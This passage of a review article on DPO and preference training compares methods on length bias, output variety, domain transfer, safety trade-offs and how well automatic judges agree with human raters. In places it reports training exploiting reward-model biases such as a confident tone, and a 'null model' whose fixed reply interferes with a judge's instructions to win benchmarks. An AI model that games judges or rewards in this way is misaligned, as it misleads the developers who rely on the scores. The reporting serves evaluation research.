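All these corrections rely on the assumption that some of the preference for length is a mistake, but the comparisons cannot show whether it is. *BA-DPO* proves that the votes would be identical whether a feature such as length makes answers better or all the annotators share a bias towards it. So the developer has to decide how much of the preference to keep.

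Like R-DPO, the method in that paper adds a term inside the logistic function when the two answers differ in length. It estimates how much each annotator favours long answers rather than fixing the size of the term in advance. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements from 227 identified annotators, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The method removed about half of the extra length that DPO produces, with no loss of judged quality. The researchers criticise R-DPO and SamPO for correcting only length, which can leave other biases in place.

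Penalising length can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, as R-DPO's objective does. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

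Lamparth and colleagues argue that a reward model has several biases, so when a penalty removes the benefit of longer answers, training exploits another feature that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone. They found that none of 30 published methods for reducing such biases had enough reported evidence to rule out this substitution. They recommend checking a trained model's answers for confidence and sycophancy as well as length. The experiment did not include R-DPO, so it is unclear whether the same substitution occurs there.

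### Measuring variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Researchers usually measure this by having the model answer each prompt many times and comparing the answers. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) calculated three scores for variety from 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. The wording score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The meaning score is 1 minus the average similarity between summaries, after each summary is converted into a list of numbers that represents its content. The logic score uses a model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

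The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained first with SFT on Reddit summaries and then with preference training on human comparisons of such summaries.

| Method | Wording | Meaning | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |

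DPO and PPO roughly halved the variety of meaning in answers, while KTO preserved most of it. But KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, which may account for some of the difference. Karouzos and colleagues say online reinforcement learning preserves variety, but PPO, an online method, scored lowest in this test for variety of both wording and meaning.

The text used for SFT mattered at least as much. After SFT on news summaries and the same preference training, every method scored 0.30 or 0.31 for variety of meaning, the same as SFT alone. Variety fell furthest when the researchers replaced the human data with "pseudo-labels", using new summaries of news articles by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the chosen answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. The score for variety of meaning was then 0.07 after either DPO or SFT on the large model's summaries,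 so SFT alone was enough to cause the collapse.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained the original LLaMA 7B model on general instructions and safety data with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Their variety score also uses 16 answers per prompt but averages measures of wording, meaning and implication. On prompts like those in training, the score was 0.469 for the SFT model and between 0.459 and 0.485 for the four methods. But one component of the score, variety of meaning, fell from 0.258 after SFT to 0.246 with DPO and 0.216 with KTO.

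Sampling temperature, which controls randomness, had a far larger effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the DPO model's overall variety score from 0.152 to 0.474. Factual accuracy did not consistently fall, but the answers became less concise. A developer can recover some variety this way without retraining. The two studies may disagree because Janiak and colleagues trained on a broad mix of tasks and Karouzos and colleagues on a single one.

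Whether lower variety matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who wants one accurate summary of a report loses nothing if 15 other attempts would have been nearly identical. A lower logic score is even desirable here, because it means the summaries contradict each other less. But a user who asks for ten story ideas will notice the repetition, and thousands of people who each ask for a story may all get much the same one.

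These scores also miss some kinds of repetition, because they compare answers to the same prompt. The models trained on pseudo-labels often used one template to summarise unrelated articles, starting with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or recommends. The full pattern appeared in about 10% of their summaries, a share similar to that in the larger model's own summaries, but in only about 0.2% of summaries written by people. A person reading a page of these summaries would notice the repetition, but a judge cannot detect it when it sees only one summary at a time.

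### Training on one subject and answering on another

Karouzos and colleagues mainly studied how well preference training carries over to new material. They trained models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. GPT-5 nano compared each model's summary with the human-written one from the same dataset. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's win rates when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data.

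| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The study treats the gap as a measure of brittleness and concludes that offline methods over-specialise, but the win rates support a milder conclusion. On news articles, DPO was within two points of PPO and GRPO and 22 points above SFT, so its large gap comes from doing much better on Reddit posts rather than worse on news. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, after SFT on both kinds of text, DPO won 66.9% of news comparisons and GRPO about 56%, although DPO again had the larger gap. PPO's negative gap isn't evidence of robustness either, since PPO training made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts.

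Adding the new subject to the SFT data improved transfer without any new preference data. When the Llama model's SFT data included news as well as Reddit posts, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 68.5%. Pseudo-labels raised it to 78.5%, and SFT on the same generated summaries reached 83.4%. To separate the effect of the large model's writing quality from that of the subject, the team also had it write summaries of Reddit posts. DPO on those summaries reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the gain came from training on news.

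These high win rates call for some caution. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5 nano chose the large model's summary over the human one 96.5% of the time, so a model that learned to copy the large model's style would win often, whether or not readers liked its summaries.

An automatic judge can also miss some failures of transfer. In another test, the researchers trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Win rates hardly fell. But when a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model said that they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, and left out the culinary advice a cook would expect. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, this model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a DPO model trained on cooking pseudo-labels rose from 75.5%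 to 79.0%.

### Safety and its trade-offs

Transfer to unfamiliar requests is especially important for safety, because a developer cannot anticipate every harmful question. Janiak and colleagues trained models on SafeRLHF and tested them on harmful prompts from two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model judged the answers. For harmful requests, it also scored proactivity (explaining the danger or suggesting a safe alternative instead of just refusing). For ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, it scored conciseness and factual accuracy. The last three columns give the share of answers at least as good as a reference answer, with proactivity adjusted for how often the model refused correctly. All figures are for a temperature of 1.0.

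| Method | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Proactivity, BeaverTails | Conciseness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.1% | 91.3% | 9.9% | 48.7% | 60.5% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 63.2% | 25.6% | 66.2% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 31.9% | 66.9% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 62.1% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 46.1% | 56.1% | 58.9% |

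The SFT model scored poorly, which is unsurprising because it had seen no safety data. Among the other methods, DPO and PPO were much safer than KTO and ORPO on unfamiliar prompts. DPO refused 2.2% of the harmless AlpacaEval requests and PPO 5.2%, so neither was safer simply because it refused everything. People who checked 1,920 of the judge's verdicts agreed with it 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

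DPO was the least concise method on ordinary requests, but its long answers seem to have helped it explain its refusals. Janiak and colleagues consider PPO the best compromise between conciseness and well-explained refusals. A developer of a crisis helpline might choose differently from a developer of a search tool, and a single win rate for each method would not show this trade-off.

DPO did well here, but it was far less safe than PPO in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The training pairs probably explain much of the difference, because Janiak and colleagues kept only the SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The same filter had also helped DPO in the earlier experiment.

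Whether DPO or KTO does better also depends on the experiment. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on SafeRLHF prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence, using OpenAI's moderation software to flag unsafe answers. Without SFT, 76.5% of answers from the KTO-trained model passed, compared with 58.1% from the DPO-trained model. The software checks only for harmful content, so an irrelevant or useless answer would also pass.

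In the same study, DPO undid some of the model's safety training. After SFT on safe answers written by the larger Llama model, 95.6% of OLMo 3's answers to prompts about violence passed. Further training with DPO, using those safe answers as the chosen ones, reduced the figure to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%, as did DPO when used on Llama 3.1. ORPO used the same learning rate as DPO, so its SFT term may have preserved the model's safety.

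## Do automatic scores agree with human judges?

Win rates from GPT-4 or another automatic judge support claims about human preferences only if people would favour the same methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a human study that tested this for Reddit summaries. Few later papers on DPO include a human study, and most of those studies are small.

### People and GPT-4 in the original DPO study

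The raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors with a background in science or engineering. Each compared 25 pairs of summaries. One rater finished too late to count, which left 600 judgements.

Each pair contained one summary from the PPO model at a temperature of 0, its best setting, and one from the DPO model, the SFT model, or the same PPO model at a temperature of 1, its worst. Two people judged each pair, except in the SFT comparison, where one did. GPT-4 judged the pairs with two prompts. Under the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the important points, and the concise prompt added that the summary should have no unimportant details. All figures except those in the first row are percentages.

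| | DPO against PPO | SFT against PPO | PPO at temperature 1 against PPO at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| People agreed with each other | 65 | – | 87 |
| People agreed with GPT-4, concise prompt | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| People agreed with GPT-4, simple prompt | 70 | 77 | 86 |

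People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The standard error is about 3.4 points, allowing for the pairs that two people judged, so the lead is probably real but could be small. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's judgments would have put PPO ahead. The team noticed that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries with this prompt than people did, and used the concise prompt for its main results.

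The paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for people because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. This is an easy standard to meet when people often disagree. If the majority were the same size on every pair, 65% agreement between people would mean that about 77% of them shared the majority view. A judge that always chose the majority's favourite would then agree with individual people about 77% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

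### What 70% agreement does to a win rate

Suppose people prefer method A's answers to method B's on 60 prompts out of 100, and an automatic judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever method they prefer. The judge then prefers A on 42 of the 60 prompts where people did and on 12 of the other 40, so A's win rate is 54% instead of 60%. A still wins, but the judge's random errors shrink its lead, as they would in the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues. Detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many prompts.

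The outcome is very different if the judge's errors favour one method, perhaps because that method writes longer answers. In each row of this table, the judge agrees with people on 70 of the 100 prompts.

| Judge's errors | Agreement when people prefer A | Agreement when people prefer B | A's win rate with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the method | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| All in favour of A | 100% | 25% | 90% |
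| All in favour of B | 50% | 100% | 30% |

If an automatic judge agrees with humans on 70% of comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 60% could score anywhere from 30% to 90%. Using more prompts reduces random error but not this bias.

The original DPO study shows both patterns. When comparing SFT with PPO, GPT-4 with the concise prompt disagreed with people on 21% of judgements and put SFT's win rate 11 points lower than they did. About 16 points of that disagreement must have favoured PPO, and about 5 must have favoured SFT. When comparing DPO with PPO, the same prompt's disagreements nearly balanced, with 18.5 points in PPO's favour and 14.5 in DPO's. The simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often on this second comparison, but it was the worse prompt for comparing the two methods because its errors favoured PPO by 20.5 points to 9.5, enough to reverse the result.

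### A judge that always chose the trained model

Beikzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide a more extreme case in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that balances several goals, to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to answer people seeking mental-health support. GPT-5 ranked the training answers while playing patients, whose profiles came from a survey of people with recent mental health disorders. GPT-5 then judged the trained model in the same way, with different patient profiles.

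Six licensed clinicians compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. The published figures imply that the majority preferred the trained model on 64 questions and the original on 27, with 9 ties. On the 91 questions where the clinicians had a majority, GPT-5 chose the trained model every time, while the clinicians chose it about 70% of the time.

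Beikzadeh and colleagues point out that GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of these questions, whereas an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 65.5% of the time. But a judge that ignored the answers and always chose the trained model would also have scored 70.3%. They acknowledge that Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was zero here. GPT-5 did somewhat better on safety, where its choices varied. It matched the majority on 71.6% of those questions, though individual clinicians reached 80.0%.

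### Other human tests of DPO and its variants

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) had people evaluate SFT, DPO, PPO and a new variant, TUR-DPO, which gives extra reward to well-structured reasoning and less weight to pairs whose order is uncertain. Two raters judged 200 items for each task, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The table gives human win rates against a strong language model.

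| | SFT | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 58.2% | 64.7% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 55.9% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 64.1% |

PPO did slightly better than DPO on both tasks, the opposite of the original study's result for summaries. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so neither three-point gap is strong evidence that PPO is better. The automatic judge's win rates for DPO and TUR-DPO were within one point of the human ones. When the judge and the human raters disagreed, the judge had sometimes rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims. Inconsistencies in the paper call for caution. For example, it says TUR-DPO needs about 15% more computing than DPO but reports 42 GPU-hours for TUR-DPO and 48 for DPO.

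The largest of these tests is in *MaPPO* (2025), which adds prior knowledge to DPO's training objective. For each of 1,000 prompts, five raters compared answers from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. The majority preferred the MaPPO model's answer on 59.4% of prompts, with a margin of error of three points. An automatic judge chose it on only 52.9%.

Majority voting may account for some of that difference. If each rater independently preferred MaPPO's answer 55% of the time, at least three of the five would prefer it on about 59% of prompts. The gap between the automatic judge and a typical rater may therefore be smaller than the gap between the two reported figures.

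In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), annotators ranked the four paraphrases in each of 260 sets, where each paraphrase came from a different model. The DPO model's paraphrase came first in 40% of sets according to the paper's text, or 49% according to its chart, compared with 33% for the SFT model. The two models were trained on different datasets, which may explain part of this lead.

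For *LPOI* (2025), three crowdworkers compared answers to each of 80 questions about images. They preferred the answers from a model trained with LPOI, which learns from ranked lists of answers, to those from one trained with DPO. The instructions asked for the more accurate and reliable answer, which is easier to agree on than the more pleasing one. Agreement was fairly high, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.74 on one set of questions and 0.82 on the other (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

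People do not always notice a difference when a model is trained on better preference data. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, worked with seven scholars to write answers consistent with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They added this material to the training data of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the three senior scholars compared the results on 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. Adding the scholars' 2,800 example answers to the SFT stage won 51.3% of judgements and lost 14.4%. Also adding their 5,400 preference pairs to the DPO stage won 28.0% and lost 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

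Every model went through a DPO stage, so this was not a test of DPO against SFT. The scholars' pairs made up less than 3% of the 195,000 pairs in that stage, so a small effect is unsurprising.

These tests suggest that people notice the benefit of preference training, but they provide little evidence about which method is best. The inventors of TUR-DPO, MaPPO and LPOI ran the comparisons of their own methods with DPO, as did Lu and colleagues for SamPO. None of these human tests includes IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO.

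### How AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, it receives the tested model's answer and its own in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first because people in its data also favoured longer answers. But developers could then raise a model's score by making its answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

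Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. For each tested model, they fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, and $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of these length differences, puts them on a common scale, and φ measures how much they affect the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, and how strongly difficulty affects this model, ψ. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities.

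Suppose the terms for strength and difficulty add up to −0.5, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the model's chance of winning from 38% to 53%.

With this correction, the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. A Mistral model trained with KTO, whose answers averaged 2,521 characters, dropped from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most, so part of their earlier success seems to have come from the length of their answers.

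Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But those models ranged from small early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge that can rank such different models may not be able to separate two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model that score within a few points of each other. Most comparisons of DPO with its variants involve models this similar, so even a correlation of 0.98 is weaker support for using the scores to compare training methods than it appears.

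The correction can also fail when a model's answers are always much longer. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a training method related to Nash learning raised average length to 7,506 characters, more than five times the base model's. If nearly every answer is two or three standard deviations longer than its rival, the tanh term is close to 1 on nearly every prompt. The formula then cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

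Scores from different years are not on the same scale. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the original judge, so researchers now use other judges and sometimes other comparison models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* warns that its win rates against GPT-4o are not comparable with those in earlier work, which used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the comparison model. Changing the judge alone can have a large effect. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself as the judge, although all three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order.

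### Arena-Hard and the reward for style

In Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer to each question. It then compares the tested model's answer with the older GPT-4's and rates the difference on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined which qualities affect the judge's overall rating by having it also rate each answer's correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across a set of models and four judges, the ranking by style was identical to the overall ranking. The correlation with the overall ranking was 0.91 for correctness and 0.10 for conciseness.

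These correlations do not prove that style drives the verdict, because the same judge gave all the ratings and may have rated an answer's style highly because it preferred the answer overall. In a more convincing second experiment, the team altered every answer from a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO and measured how much of the score this removed, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
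|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

So a model that put a false statement in every answer would have lost far less than one that was rude or brief. People might also punish an obnoxious tone severely, so the 96% is not necessarily a mistake. The mild penalty for errors is harder to defend, although a reader who doesn't know the subject could miss the errors too.

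An automatic judge can predict people's votes fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether answers are correct. For eight leading models, Arena-Hard's automatic scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes but only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena's correlation with HELM was 0.68.

### Answers written for the judge

A developer can also target the scoring method directly. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the rival's. The altered set's uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of short length. Their final version limits how much of the result can be attributed to length, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

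In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. The reply answers nothing, so no person would prefer it, but its wording interferes with the judge's instructions. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than any of the DPO-trained models described so far.

The result shows that a high score alone is not proof of good answers. It does not mean that published DPO scores are fraudulent, because ordinary preference training is unlikely to find that exact reply. Misleading scores are more likely when developers repeatedly choose settings by their AlpacaEval 2 score, or when they train on one model's verdicts and then use the same model as the judge, as in the psychotherapy study.

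### Biases of human raters

Human judges also have biases, apart from differences in taste between groups. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and asked people to check them for errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones. A method that makes a model sound more confident could therefore win more human votes without making it more accurate.

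Length may also have influenced the scholars in the study by Sencar and colleagues. Answers from the model with the new SFT data averaged 340 words, and those from the model without it averaged 152. The longer the first model's answer was relative to the second's, the more likely it was to win. The scholars were instructed to value complete reasoning and context, so this may be a sound preference rather than a bias.

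Raters' preferences also depend on the setting in which they judge an answer. *AD4EDU* (2026) tested spoken descriptions of lecture slides with four blind and low-vision raters. They usually chose the longer description, although professional guidelines recommend brevity. The raters heard each description on its own, but in a real lecture a longer one would take time away from the lecturer.

### Judges in 2026

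Language-model judges have become much stronger since GPT-4, but they still often disagree with people. In the lecture study, GPT-5.6 matched an individual rater's choice on 67.4% of pairs on average and Claude Opus 5 on 65.6%, compared with 64.1% for the other human raters. All four people agreed on 57 of the 400 pairs, and on those pairs every language-model judge matched them more than 87% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore between people, and a better model cannot remove it.

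*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) similarly found that the automatic judge agreed with people more often when the people agreed more with each other. Five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. On those unanimous responses, the judge matched people 93% of the time on a two-way label but 63% of the time on a finer rating scale.

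More specific questions also improve agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and automatic judges decided whether a response broke a stated rule. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This is a good result for checking rules, but a win rate depends on a broader judgement of which answer is better.

How a study treats ties also affects agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. People seldom chose opposite winners. A study that forces everyone to pick a winner would turn some of those ties into arbitrary votes and make both people and automatic judges look less reliable.

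Even with 2026 models, whether DPO appears to help can depend on how outputs are judged. The lecture study also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT and then DPO. When GPT-5.5 scored each description separately against the professional guidelines, the DPO model averaged 6.3 out of 10 and the SFT model 5.4. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 compared the models' descriptions side by side, both favoured the SFT model, though not by a statistically significant margin. The blind and low-vision raters never compared these two models, so it is unclear which they would have preferred.
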